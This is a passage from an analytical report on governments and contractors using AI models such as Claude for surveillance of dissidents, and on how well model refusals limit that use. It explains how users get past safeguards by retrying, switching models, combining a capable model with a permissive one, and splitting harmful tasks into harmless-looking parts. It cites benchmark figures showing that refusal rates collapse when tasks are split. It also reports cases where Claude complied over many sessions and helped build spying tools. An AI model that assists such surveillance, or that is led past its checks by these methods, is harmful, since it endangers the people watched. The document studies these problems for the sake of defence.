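An AI company that investigates misuse can see what users asked for, often in their own words and in their office's own format. This is better evidence of an operation's aims than outsiders usually get. For example, one person at the religious-affairs desk told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. But users can also exaggerate. The Iranian organisation's figure of 6,388 profiles is its own claim, and a contractor drafting a sales brochure has a strong incentive to overstate what it can do.

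Anthropic sees much less of what happens next. It usually cannot tell whether a supervisor read a briefing, whether a dossier was accurate or whether the police visited anyone. Its confidence levels refer to how sure it is about who ran an operation, so even a "high confidence" case may include no evidence of what the operators gained. It also has no comparison with similar work done without AI for any of the cases.

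Some of the larger claims are also weaker in the chapter's case descriptions than in its overview. The overview says the Iranian unit analysed "hundreds of thousands" of posts, but the case description gives the number as 155,216. The overview also says the unit selected 39 accounts to monitor, whereas the description says only that the analysis named them. These differences are small, and anyone who reads past the overview can find the precise figures. But other outlets may repeat the overview, as Axios did when it quoted the description of the religious-affairs office, and a figure is no more certain for being repeated.

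Anthropic also has an interest in how these stories come across. The story of one consultant and Claude replacing an engineering department is a warning, but it also makes the product look capable, and catching the culprits makes the company look vigilant. But the company also admits that its safeguards performed unevenly and that in one case Claude went along with an operation across many sessions. It had little to gain by inventing these failures, so the admissions are probably the most trustworthy part of the chapter. The claims about how many people Claude replaced are probably the least trustworthy.

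One case has outside corroboration. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described the S2T brochure from the Colombian leak, and the brochure's contents closely match what Anthropic saw in 2026. This supports the attribution and weakens any claim that Claude created the threat, because the brochure appeared before Anthropic released Claude to the public. S2T was already offering fake accounts that could infiltrate private chat groups and harvest their member lists. Claude may have made the accounts more convincing and the sorting easier, but no one has published a comparison of the old product with the new.

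### What outside researchers and other companies add

In October 2026, three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists and journalists, published a commentary on Anthropic's cases, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026). It focuses on governments that pursue their critics abroad. According to a detailed summary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), the commentary describes four changes. Models replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that repression used to require, assemble scattered public information into profiles, and let a few employees supervise a routine that runs every day. The results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants.

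The first three changes fit the cases well. The evidence for the fourth is thinner, and the researchers acknowledge that Anthropic's account doesn't show that scouting venues led to a physical attack. They also note that one company can see only part of the activity, over a short period, and that some of its attributions are uncertain. Their reading is valuable because they have long experience with the people states target. But every case they discuss comes from Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the facts. They regard the cases as rare operational detail in a debate that had relied mostly on guesses based on what the technology could do.

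In their earlier interviews, people who had experienced digital threats from abroad described fear and isolation, and some censored themselves or gave up their advocacy. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* likewise counts self-censorship among the main consequences. Someone who believes that a government reads every post may stop posting, even if the government's files are inaccurate. A measure of uplift based on accuracy would therefore miss some operations that succeed in silencing critics. The published cases show only a handful of operations, and no one knows how many others manage without a model, so they don't support Tech Policy Press' claim that AI is a "core engine" of this repression.

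OpenAI has reported a similar case. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* describes how, according to the company's February 2026 threat report, a Chinese Communist Party official's use of ChatGPT helped investigators uncover a worldwide campaign against the party's critics. People in the campaign had impersonated US immigration officials. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of influence operations, called the campaign "industrialized". The case is very informative about how China pursues its critics, but it is weak evidence of uplift, because the official's conversations could have exposed the campaign even if ChatGPT was not essential to it.

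A year earlier, OpenAI had described accounts that used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring protests in the West. OpenAI could not confirm the users' claim that the tool sent reports to Chinese security services. As in Mali, ChatGPT helped with the software, and the tool itself seemed to rely on a different model. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence staff reported that state-backed hackers used its Gemini model for tasks such as researching organisations they might target. Iranian groups used it most. Google concluded that Gemini made the hackers more productive but had not given them new abilities. Models were much weaker then, so the finding about new abilities may be out of date.

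Three companies have described state users who do the same sorts of work with different models, so the pattern is very unlikely to be an artefact of how Anthropic investigates. These accounts do not help estimate how common such use is. Pundyk and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may encounter operations like those Anthropic has found, but that companies do not report them in any standard way. If one company publishes ten cases and another publishes two, the first may have more abusers, be better at detecting them, or have chosen to publish more.

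### Does cheaper surveillance change who gets watched?

Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. If he is right, the added harm falls mainly on people who were already at risk.

Much of the evidence supports him. The targets include Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong followers, Hong Kong democrats and opponents of the Iranian regime, all of whom these governments were pursuing long before language models existed. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025) cites research by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. Freedom House found that 48 governments had physically targeted people in 103 other countries between 2014 and 2024. The number of incidents has grown every year since it began publishing the data in 2021,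 and part of that growth came before models were useful for this work. In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, his testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, Deibert (2026) describes more than two decades of Citizen Lab investigations into surveillance and cyber espionage.

But "whom governments target" can refer to communities or to individuals, and Klein's claim is much more convincing about communities. Suppose an office once had time to keep files on only the 100 most prominent members of an exile movement, and a model lets it cover 2,000. The community is the same, but 1,900 more of its members have files, and they might include choir members and people who once signed a petition. The college teacher and the private citizens among the religious-affairs desk's targets may be people of this kind, though the desk could have been interested in them all along.

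The published cases would mostly involve familiar targets even if governments had started to watch new ones. This is because investigators recognise an operation as repression partly by its targets, when they are people whom that government is known to repress. A Chinese office that asks about Falun Gong stands out. If an office began to build files on people who complain about their landlords, its requests might look like ordinary administration, and the company might never notice. Pundyk and colleagues seem to have a related worry, since they advise companies not to rely on easily recognised keywords of repression.

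Klein's remark concerns states, but cheaper surveillance may have more effect on who conducts it than on whom states watch. In its September collection, Anthropic also describes a network that it links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. At least four people in the network worked for the official media of the group's political wing, but Anthropic could not verify how far the leadership directed them. The network collected material from over 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of these people. Claude also read about 8,400 posts by an activist to imitate him in live conversations with his contacts.

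An exile group has far fewer staff than a security ministry and can't order a telephone company to hand over records. It probably couldn't have profiled people on this scale a few years ago, so models may well have helped it more than they helped any of the Chinese offices. A second organisation now keeps notes on the arrests and state of mind of people inside Iran, and they may be writing to a model when they think they are discussing politics with a friend.

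The Malian platform poses a different difficulty for Klein's view because it collects records on the whole population, so the state doesn't have to choose its targets in advance. An officer can request a dossier on any phone number later. The service may well be interested in the same journalists and opposition figures as before, but if someone who ignores politics today joins the opposition in three years, the service could already have three years of their calls.

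## When do models refuse surveillance work, and what does refusing stop?

Claude refused some of these operators' most openly abusive requests but did much of the reading, translating and programming in the same operations. A refusal protects someone only if the operator then gets less of the work done, so the number of refused requests is a poor measure of what refusals achieve.

### How a model learns to decline

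In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. A model with only this training will attempt almost any request. Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant, and this second stage includes refusal training.

The developer starts with a written policy on what the model should and shouldn't help with. Staff, contractors or other models then write example requests. Some clearly break the policy, such as a request to list an activist's debts and family troubles so that police can pressure her. Others look similar but are allowed, such as a biographer's request for a timeline of a dead politician's travels. The model produces several answers to each request, and people or another model grade them against the policy. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to give answers like the highly graded ones. After enough examples,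 the model also declines new requests that resemble the prohibited ones it trained on.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's training and testing, mentions paid workers who choose between answers, check them for safety and attack the model to test it. Anthropic also began using its findings on real misuse to train its models after the Chinese "stability maintenance" cases, in which police and security offices used Claude to monitor people they saw as troublemakers.

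Tests of refusal need to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model could pass by declining everything. Developers call unnecessary refusals "over-refusal" and try to keep them rare. A model can also answer part of a request, which OpenAI calls "safe completion". For example, it might explain how company registers work but not compile a file on someone who asked not to be profiled.

Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse, which is less dependable than a rule in an ordinary program. The model may decline a request in one conversation and accept a similar one in another. It also has only the conversation and any attached documents to go on, so it can't check who the user is or where the answer will go. A biographer and a security officer who type the same words about the same person will get much the same answer.

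### The developers' written rules

Developers write some rules for their customers and others for the model. A customer can break the customer rules without the model refusing, and the developer then has to notice the violation and act against the account.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a detailed example of the first kind. Customers may not track someone without consent through their location, online activity, communications or associations. The ban includes tracking "through analysis of previously collected data", so it covers most pattern-of-life analysis. Customers also may not build or improve tools for prohibited surveillance, or have the model suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. The guidance naming ten citizens for "control" clearly broke this last rule.

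Other rules depend on the customer's purpose. Anthropic forbids customers to identify the owner of a pseudonymous account or compile a dossier "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". It allows journalism, authorised security research and analysis that people have agreed to, as long as these don't serve a prohibited purpose. A newspaper may therefore use Claude to find out who controls the tanker in the earlier example, but the tanker's owner may not use it to find and punish the sailor who writes anonymously about life on board. The two conversations could look very similar if the owner doesn't mention punishment.

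Anthropic may also agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate, so the public rules may not be the ones that apply to a particular agency. An earlier version of the policy contained exceptions for police back-office tools, but Anthropic rewrote that part because people sometimes couldn't tell what it allowed. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which covers agents (models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision), repeats the ban on monitoring people without notice or consent and also rules out profiles based on protected or sensitive characteristics.

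The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is a document of the second kind, written for the model and used in its training. It relies more on explanation than on lists of forbidden acts. Privacy and freedom from undue surveillance are among the many values Anthropic asks Claude to weigh. Anthropic also argues that people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and other staff to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by replacing them. It wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, as some of those staff would have. This argument applies directly to the religious-affairs desk, where a model took over work that would once have required analysts, any of whom could have objected or talked to a reporter.

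OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) sets "red lines", including that nobody should use OpenAI's models to facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance". It also commits the company to protecting people's privacy in their interactions with AI. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and neither users nor companies building products on the model can override the highest, "root" rules.

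The red line would clearly cover a platform like the one in Mali. It is harder to apply to a file on one person, which isn't mass surveillance but might be part of a persecution. Anthropic's usage policy deals with such a file more directly, although the model would still have to infer the file's purpose.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. The new version's explanation of the purpose of root rules puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. A new passage also prohibits the model from getting round a prohibition by delegating the work.

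Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and the constitution's emphasis on character. He complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases. If he is right, this lack of guidance matters a great deal for surveillance, where most requests are neither clearly innocent nor clearly abusive.

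These documents describe what the companies want their models to do. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully match it.

### What a refusal rate measures

Before releasing a model, Anthropic sends it requests that violate the company's policies, each in a separate conversation, and records the share of harmless responses. In April 2026 Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, according to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to that model's system card. Opus 4.6 had scored about 99.2%. Mythos Preview therefore gave harmful responses to about 22 requests in a thousand, compared with about 8 for Opus 4.6.

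Both figures combine many kinds of harmful request, including ones about drugs and child abuse, so neither shows how often models refuse surveillance work such as tracking and profiling. That rate could be higher or lower.

Later models have not improved steadily. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled requests touching on its usage policy about as well as earlier models and rarely refused harmless ones. In July, it reported that Opus 5 still gave harmless answers to a high share of harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones. But in September, it found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

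A test of this kind measures whether a model refuses when one message contains all the evidence of harm. That evidence has to be fairly clear for the testers to agree on the right answer. In contrast, a surveillance office's request may be one of hundreds, most of them for a translation or a summary, and the evidence of harm may be a heading in an attached template.

Longer test conversations come closer to real use. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its longer tracking and surveillance tests to reflect newer kinds of abuse. Across all its safety tests, the model did about as well as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and was quicker to raise concerns. For instance, it might ask what a document was for before starting to write it. The model can't independently check the user's answer, but an early question is still more useful than a late refusal, because by the end of a long conversation the user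 may already have most of the work.

Test conditions may also differ from real use. Anthropic found signs that Sonnet 5 can internally distinguish, to a large extent, between the two. The company has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far but considers the trend worth watching. Results can vary by product. Mythos 5.1 behaved better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions to each conversation.

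A failure rate per request is also lower than the failure rate per user, because users can ask more than once. If every attempt had the same 2.16% chance of getting a harmful answer, a user who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9784¹⁰ ≈ 20%.

Real attempts, unlike those in this calculation, are not independent. A model will refuse some requests however often someone repeats them and accept others the first time. The calculation shows only that a small failure rate can matter when users are persistent.

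### What Claude declined in the documented cases

The table gives the refusals that Anthropic reported in its September collection for operations involving surveillance, along with what the operators obtained anyway.

| Operation | What Claude declined | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment of informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Several requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale | Profiled people, wrote and translated recruitment messages |
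| Two Iranian units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Wrote much of their surveillance software, analysed tweets |
| Chinese "stability maintenance", first case | A weekly report | Later produced guidance naming 10 citizens |
| Chinese "stability maintenance", another case | No refusal reported | Complied over many sessions |
| Iranian developer of spying tools | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Wrote and tested components of the tools |

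Anthropic mentions no refusals in its accounts of the religious-affairs desk, the Chinese briefing service, the commercial profiling platform and the Malian interception system. The company may have left out refusals it did not think worth reporting.

In the Syrian operation, Claude refused what Anthropic regards as some of the most severe requests. An interrogation or a large network of fake people could have done serious harm, and nothing in the account suggests the operator got them elsewhere. But the operator's main handicap was not knowing Arabic, and Claude supplied the Arabic, so the refusals left most of the uplift in place.

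In the Iranian case, Claude was more willing to write software than to profile people. This is unfortunate because refusing to profile someone prevents only one profile, while a finished program can collect the identities of thousands of people. (The next section explains why a request for such a program may look like ordinary web development.) The refusals also did not stop all the profiling or propaganda. Claude's analysis of the tweets still named opposition accounts, and another operator at the same location as one of the units had Claude imitate three Iranian writers and prepare material about the succession to the Supreme Leader.

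The "stability maintenance" refusal achieved the least. Claude first declined to process and write a weekly report, which Anthropic notes was the right decision. But the operator tried again and got the guidance naming ten citizens, which is at least as harmful as the report would have been. Unless the delay mattered, the refusal prevented almost none of the uplift.

The developer in the last row used free accounts across 16 single-member organisations. They built tools to steal passwords from people in Iran and spy on their devices, using web pages about avoiding censorship as bait. A 90% refusal rate on openly malicious requests is fairly high, though below the rates in Anthropic's tests. But safeguards worked less consistently when the developer divided the work into smaller pieces, and Claude helped build the tools.

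In a similar case outside surveillance, a company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform for profiling Malaysian voters and running fake accounts. Claude identified one of the company's documents as material for political defamation and refused or partly refused at several points, but the company kept building the platform.

### From refused requests to lost uplift

We can define the effect of refusals as the share of uplift they remove once the user has tried again or turned to the next-best tool. Let B be what a person could do without any language model, M what they could do with a model that never refused, and R what they actually manage. Then

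effect of refusals = (M − R) / (M − B).

The effect of refusing ranges from zero, if the user eventually gets everything a fully compliant model would have provided, to 100%, if they end up working as they would have without a model.

The baseline B has to exclude all language models for this to make sense. If an office could switch to a rival model that is almost as good, and B included that rival, the first model's uplift would be tiny. Its refusals might then appear to remove all of that uplift, even though the office had lost almost nothing.

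Even if a model always refuses the worst request in a case, the user may keep most of the benefit, because other requests may save more work. Suppose a case takes an officer ten hours without a model and two hours with one that refuses nothing. If the model reads and translates the sources but refuses to judge which of the people in them would be easiest to pressure, the officer makes that judgement alone, in half an hour instead of five minutes. The refusal adds 25 minutes to the case, which reduces the eight-hour saving by about 5%.

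The figure is larger if we count cases. In a 40-hour week, the officer could complete 4 cases without a model, 20 with a fully compliant one and about 16.6 with the one that refuses. The effect is then (20 − 16.6)/(20 − 4), or roughly 22%. Once a model has shortened each case, an extra 25 minutes per case reduces the number the officer can complete by a larger proportion. Both figures are correct, but the case-based figure is probably more relevant to the people at risk of being watched.

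The effect also depends on how users respond to a refusal. In the next example, the model refuses 90% of requests from two groups of users. The percentages are invented.

| After a refusal | Casual users | Determined users |
|---|---|---|
| Give up and lose all the uplift | 70% | 10% |
| Try again, succeed and lose 5% of the uplift | 20% | 60% |
| Switch to a tool that gives 80% of the uplift | 10% | 30% |
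| Effect of refusals | 66% | 17% |

For the determined users, the effect is 0.9 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.20), or about 17%. Raising the refusal rate from 90% to 99% would increase the effect only to about 19%. For this group, a developer would gain much more by making second attempts fail than by refusing more first attempts. The developer has little influence over how many people can switch to another model.

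### What refusals are good for

The documented cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are. Anthropic published operations that it considered notable, and an operation has to make some progress before it becomes notable. Someone who asked Claude to find an ex-partner's new address, was refused and gave up would not appear among them. Nobody knows how many such people there are. But jealous people acting on impulse have no supervisor waiting for a daily report, and often no second tool ready, so a refusal could plausibly deter a large share of them.

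Refusals can also delay a surveillance platform before it is built, which a later ban can't do. The platform was already running when Anthropic banned the Malian consultant. If Claude had declined to write the component that compiles dossiers without a warrant, the consultant would have had to write it unaided or find another programmer, though that might have delayed the platform by only a few weeks.

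Refusals also slow down determined users. An operator who has to ask again, check whether a partial answer is usable and do some steps by hand covers fewer people in a week. This delay matters most for operations that rely on volume, like the religious-affairs desk, and less for an operator who wants only ten names.

Refusals can also help investigators, because an account with a run of refused requests about dissidents is easier to find than one used only for translations. In one of the weapons cases, content that Anthropic's safeguards had flagged helped link an account to Chinese military research institutions. Refusals are only partly responsible for this kind of detection, since a developer can flag a request without refusing it. A refusal may even make later detection harder, because the user learns which requests attract attention.

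A developer may also have a reason to refuse that this measure of effect doesn't capture. Most people would think a human analyst right to refuse to draw up a list of people for the police to summon, even if the analyst knew a colleague would do it within the hour. The argument about cooperation in Anthropic's constitution rests partly on the hope that many such refusals will have an effect together. That is more realistic if several developers train their models to decline the same work.

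### The experiment that would measure it

A controlled trial could estimate the effect directly. Researchers would invent a community of people with posts, messages and records, and ask experienced analysts to produce files on some of them within a week. They would assign the analysts at random to three groups:

- The first group works with search engines and ordinary software but no language model, which gives B.
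- The second uses a model with its normal refusals and may ask again or switch to any other tool, which gives R.
- The third uses the same model with refusal training removed, which gives M.

The researchers would count the correct files each group produced and put the averages into the formula. With a fourth group that could ask again but not switch, they could measure how much of the loss people recover by asking again and how much by switching.

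Developers already have the kind of model that the third group needs. According to the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards and used it in automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but ran no uplift trials with people for that model. Even an accident like the mid-study jump in refusals that Paskov and colleagues heard about could provide a rough estimate if researchers kept careful records.

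No public study appears to have run this experiment on surveillance or any other intelligence work. One obstacle is that it would need many analysts, because the effect is a ratio of two differences and random variation between analysts can easily hide it. Suppose the model adds 20 correct files per analyst, refusals take away 4 of them, and each difference has a standard error of 3. The estimate is that refusals remove 20% of the model's benefit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10% to 50%. Halving that interval's width would take about four times as many analysts.

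The trial would also overstate the effect of refusals on security officers, the most important group, if participants gave up more easily than officers whose jobs depend on the result. Researchers could pay participants a bonus for each correct file, although this would only partly reproduce the pressure of orders from a ministry.

Developers could get more realistic evidence from their own records. They could find the requests that the model refused from accounts they later banned, then check how often the same user got equivalent work afterwards and how long it took. This would miss anything the user did with another company's model. Developers might recover some of that, because companies exchange information about abusers. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation on its platform after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender.

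## Why do the parts of a surveillance task look harmless?

Suppose a journalist is checking the background of a new minister, and a security service is compiling a file on a dissident living abroad. Both ask a model for the same five kinds of help.

| Task | The journalist, on the minister | The security service, on the dissident |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Foreign company filings | Interviews in the foreign press |
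| Summaries | Speeches and court judgments | Speeches and social media posts |
| Extracting names | Business partners and donors | Friends and fellow campaigners |
| Timeline | Jobs, payments and meetings | Jobs, journeys and meetings |
| Ranking sources | Which documents to trust most | Which documents to trust most |

A careful person would have little reason to refuse any of these jobs taken separately. The security service's work is harmful because of whom it concerns, what the service will do with the results, and how much the results reveal when combined. A single request may show none of this. Even a request that names the dissident could come from a sympathetic biographer, and one about the minister could come from a blackmailer. Users don't have to state their purpose, and the finished file, with the dissident's address, relatives and habits on one page, may exist only on the user's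 own computer.

Requests for software can reveal even less. A tool that finds the person behind a phone number needs a search form, a database query and a page of results, and so does a courier company's customer directory. The code contains no targets, because users add those after the model has written it. This is probably partly why Claude was more willing to write programs for the Iranian units than to profile people for them.

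### Unclassified facts that become secret together

Governments faced this problem with their own secrets long before language models existed. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, a US agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone, and that connection would itself qualify for classification. For example, a military base's fuel orders, its canteen's delivery dates and a notice cancelling staff leave might all be unclassified, but someone with all three could work out when a unit is about to depart. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Charles Medico's rap sheet, although that compilation threatened his privacy rather than a military plan.

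Personal data combine in the same way. Latanya Sweeney, whom Lermen and colleagues cite, found that a zip code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Hardly anyone would think their date of birth alone identifies them.

The classification rule is workable because the official applying it can see the whole compilation, whereas a model often gets one item at a time. The official also has the simpler decision of whether to release the compilation, while an AI developer wants to give the journalist the same kind of help it would deny the security service.

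Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe in *LLM Censorship* how a user can collect permitted answers in separate conversations and assemble them into something the model would have refused to write. They call this a mosaic.

### The limits of checking one answer at a time

Some users try to force a forbidden answer out of a model, and a perfect filter on its output would stop them. Others only want to infer the forbidden answer, and they may be able to do so from answers that any reasonable filter would pass. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, call these users "inferential adversaries" and propose a way to measure what they gain. Let p₀ be the probability that a user gives to the correct forbidden answer before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Then, in bits,

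leakage = p₁ × log₂(p₁/p₀).

The logarithm measures how much more confident the user has become. Multiplying by p₁ keeps the result small while the user is still mostly guessing. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold.

Suppose the tanker company wants to know which of 64 employees wrote to the newspaper, and each answer rules out half of those remaining.

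| Answers the company has | Chance of naming the right employee | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 32 | 0.03 bits |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.4 bits |
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 2.5 bits |
| 6 | Certain | 6 bits |

Each of the six answers reveals almost nothing on its own, only 0.03 bits. Six times that is about 0.2 bits, but the six answers together reveal 6 bits and identify the employee. A filter that judged each answer as if the user knew nothing else would pass all of them.

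A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to assume that the user may already know everything else. The last answer leaks 1 bit to a company that has narrowed the search to two people, about 30 times as much as it would leak to someone just starting the search. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, if no answer can leak more than ε bits to anyone, whatever they already know, then k answers leak at most kε bits. In the example, ε is 1 and k is 6, which gives the 6 bits in the table. To keep the total below half a bit, the developer would have to limit each answer to about 0.08 bits, even for a company one answer away from the name. The model would then have to withhold or blur nearly everything it could say about the matter.

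Glukhov and colleagues also prove that such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn from the model. They can still learn a lot about subjects that have little to do with the forbidden knowledge, so a safeguard against nerve gas would barely affect a gardener. But the journalist and the security service want largely the same information, such as who met whom and when. A safeguard that reliably kept this from the security service would probably make the model useless to the journalist.

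Surveillance may be even harder to prevent than the mathematics implies, because the proofs assume that the developer can specify which conclusions are forbidden. That is realistic for a weapon recipe, but whether it is safe to reveal someone's workplace depends on whether the person asking is a biographer or a stalker, so no single list would work for both. The proofs are about guarantees, though, and an imperfect check can still deter casual users.

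Glukhov and colleagues also tested the idea on 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computing that safety filters had flagged as dangerous. Small models gained more from a larger model's answers to harmless-looking related questions than from a well-known technique for tricking the larger model into giving forbidden answers. The models are from 2024, but the argument does not depend on how capable they are.

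### Combining models that are each safe

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people could misuse even a model that never writes anything malicious. Many malicious jobs include a difficult part that is harmless, and only the easy part is malicious. A capable model can do the difficult part, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the rest. Each model is safe by the usual standards, since one refuses malicious work and the other isn't good enough to do the whole job.

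Jones and colleagues tested this on 300 programming tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced such code alone, and the open-weight model Llama 2 70B did so in about 3% of cases at most. Together they succeeded in 43%, the largest gain of any pair. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Claude, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with Claude. GPT-4 judged the results in place of security experts, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They expect combinations to become more dangerous as models improve, because success generally rose with the capability of either model.

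Surveillance is even easier to divide into parts that look harmless. Reading 500 pages in three languages is difficult but harmless, and an officer can do the malicious part, deciding which of a dissident's relatives to threaten, without a model. A model that never suggests a threat could still save the office most of its reading time. In the earlier example, this kind of refusal added only 25 minutes to the officer's work on each case.

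### Work that people would divide anyway

People often divide a job for reasons other than hiding it. For example, the four-stage system that matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn pages used a cheaper stage to draw up a shortlist first, because having a reasoning model study all 89,000 accounts for every search would have been far too expensive.

Most stages of a surveillance task look like ordinary office work. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could detect and block a system that performs them, because it consists of seemingly harmless summarising, searching and ranking. Elsewhere in the study, though, they say that better refusals might provide some benefit.

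Deciding which of several named people wrote a set of posts is the stage that comes closest to revealing the task's purpose. It also added most to the system's success, so a model that refused only this stage could remove much of the gain, at least until the user found a substitute. But companies also ask models to match records when they merge two customer lists, and a refusal that was too broad would block those requests too.

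A user may not need to divide the work to avoid refusals. The researcher who first named some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews split the job into harmless-looking parts to get past safeguards, and identified 6 of 24. Lermen and colleagues did not split it for that purpose and identified 9 of 33. The success rates are almost the same, at 25% and 27%, though Lermen and colleagues describe their result as 50% more matches. The comparison is rough because neither team could check its matches against the scientists' confirmed identities, but it suggests that safeguards on the undivided task were not strict enough to make splitting worthwhile.

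### Refusals before and after the work is divided

Two benchmarks have measured how much dividing a task weakens refusals, though neither is mainly about surveillance. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful office tasks such as stealing data and falsifying records. Six of seven AI agents refused 88 to 96% of the tasks when they were whole but only 6 to 17% when they were divided. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BSD, a benchmark of dangerous biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. On its biology questions, the rate of correct answers obtained with GPT-5 rose from 1.3% for direct requests to 50.6% for divided ones.

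DecompBench also directly measures how harmless the parts look. Three safety filters, shown each part on its own, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. The agents rarely refused parts either. Kothamasu and colleagues counted a divided task as refused if the agent declined any of its parts, and tasks averaged about six parts. If refusals were independent, an agent would have refused any given part about 1 to 3% of the time.

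These results are probably close to a worst case for developers, because the researchers designed the tasks to divide into harmless parts. Real projects may not divide so neatly. A small share of the tasks, between 15 and 33, involved targeting individuals, such as by exposing a colleague's private details or identifying a whistleblower. Refusals fell for these tasks too.

The gap between the two BSD percentages exaggerates how much the model contributed. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so GPT-5's 1.3% was lower than the score someone would get by guessing among the multiple-choice answers. GPT-5 also answered only about half of the parts, so its refusals still had some effect after the questions were divided. Questions about dangerous biology may remain recognisable in pieces because the subject is unusual. Translation and timelines are common, so I expect surveillance work to resemble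 the office tasks more than the biology questions.

Real cases provide less precise evidence. Claude refused an Iranian developer's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but refused less consistently when the work came in pieces. The developer was building malware and phishing pages (fake pages that trick people into giving up their passwords) rather than analysing documents. The work included a program that recorded what people typed while they used the messaging app Telegram, and an Android app that copied a phone's contacts, messages and media. According to Anthropic, the pieces were web-development requests that were harmless individually. The company gives no refusal rate for them, so we can't calculate how much dividing the work affected refusals.

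The phishing case is also an imperfect guide to intelligence analysis, because a file on a dissident is easier to recognize for what it is than a fake login page. The page is hard to tell from a real one until someone checks where the passwords go, whereas the file contains the dissident's name and usually a good deal about their politics.

A closer parallel is a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find suppliers for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such activity is especially hard to identify because the requests, about price quotes, tender documents and suppliers, seem "individually mundane". But the purpose was clear from briefings the manager had Claude write for a director, which openly described the arrangements as a way around European trade controls.

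### What dividing the work costs

Someone who divides a task has to know how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues stated this condition in their 2023 paper, though they added that the user might also learn the structure from the model. This is hardly an obstacle for an experienced intelligence officer, who already knows the stages of an inquiry. It matters more for a novice, who most needs the model to plan the work and has to describe the goal to get a plan.

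Agents can also fail at the parts. In DecompBench, the six agents with high refusal rates fully completed between 43% and 68% of the divided tasks. For all seven agents, most failures came from mistakes in the work rather than refusals. A user therefore has to notice which part failed and repair it, which may be difficult for someone who relied on the model because they lacked the skill.

Dividing a question can also make the answers worse. When Brown and colleagues divided questions that a model would answer directly, accuracy fell. Intelligence work is likely to suffer from the same loss of context. A model that reads one document at a time may fail to connect two spellings of one person's name, or to detect that a witness contradicted herself a month later. An analyst can correct these errors afterwards, but only by doing some of the reading and comparison that the model was supposed to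 do.

Dividing the work and reassembling the results can substantially slow an office that depends on volume. In the earlier example, a case took an officer ten hours without a model and two hours with one. If these steps added an hour to each case, the officer would complete about 13 cases in a 40-hour week instead of 20. That would remove about 42% of the increase in completed cases that the model provides, nearly twice as much as its refusal to judge whom to pressure removes.

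The loss would shrink as the office gained practice and wrote down its methods, as the Chinese state security bureau did in its manual on using AI. If the extra hour fell to ten minutes, only about 10% of the uplift would disappear. But an individual stalker has no colleagues to learn from and may have only one case.

### When the purpose is in plain sight

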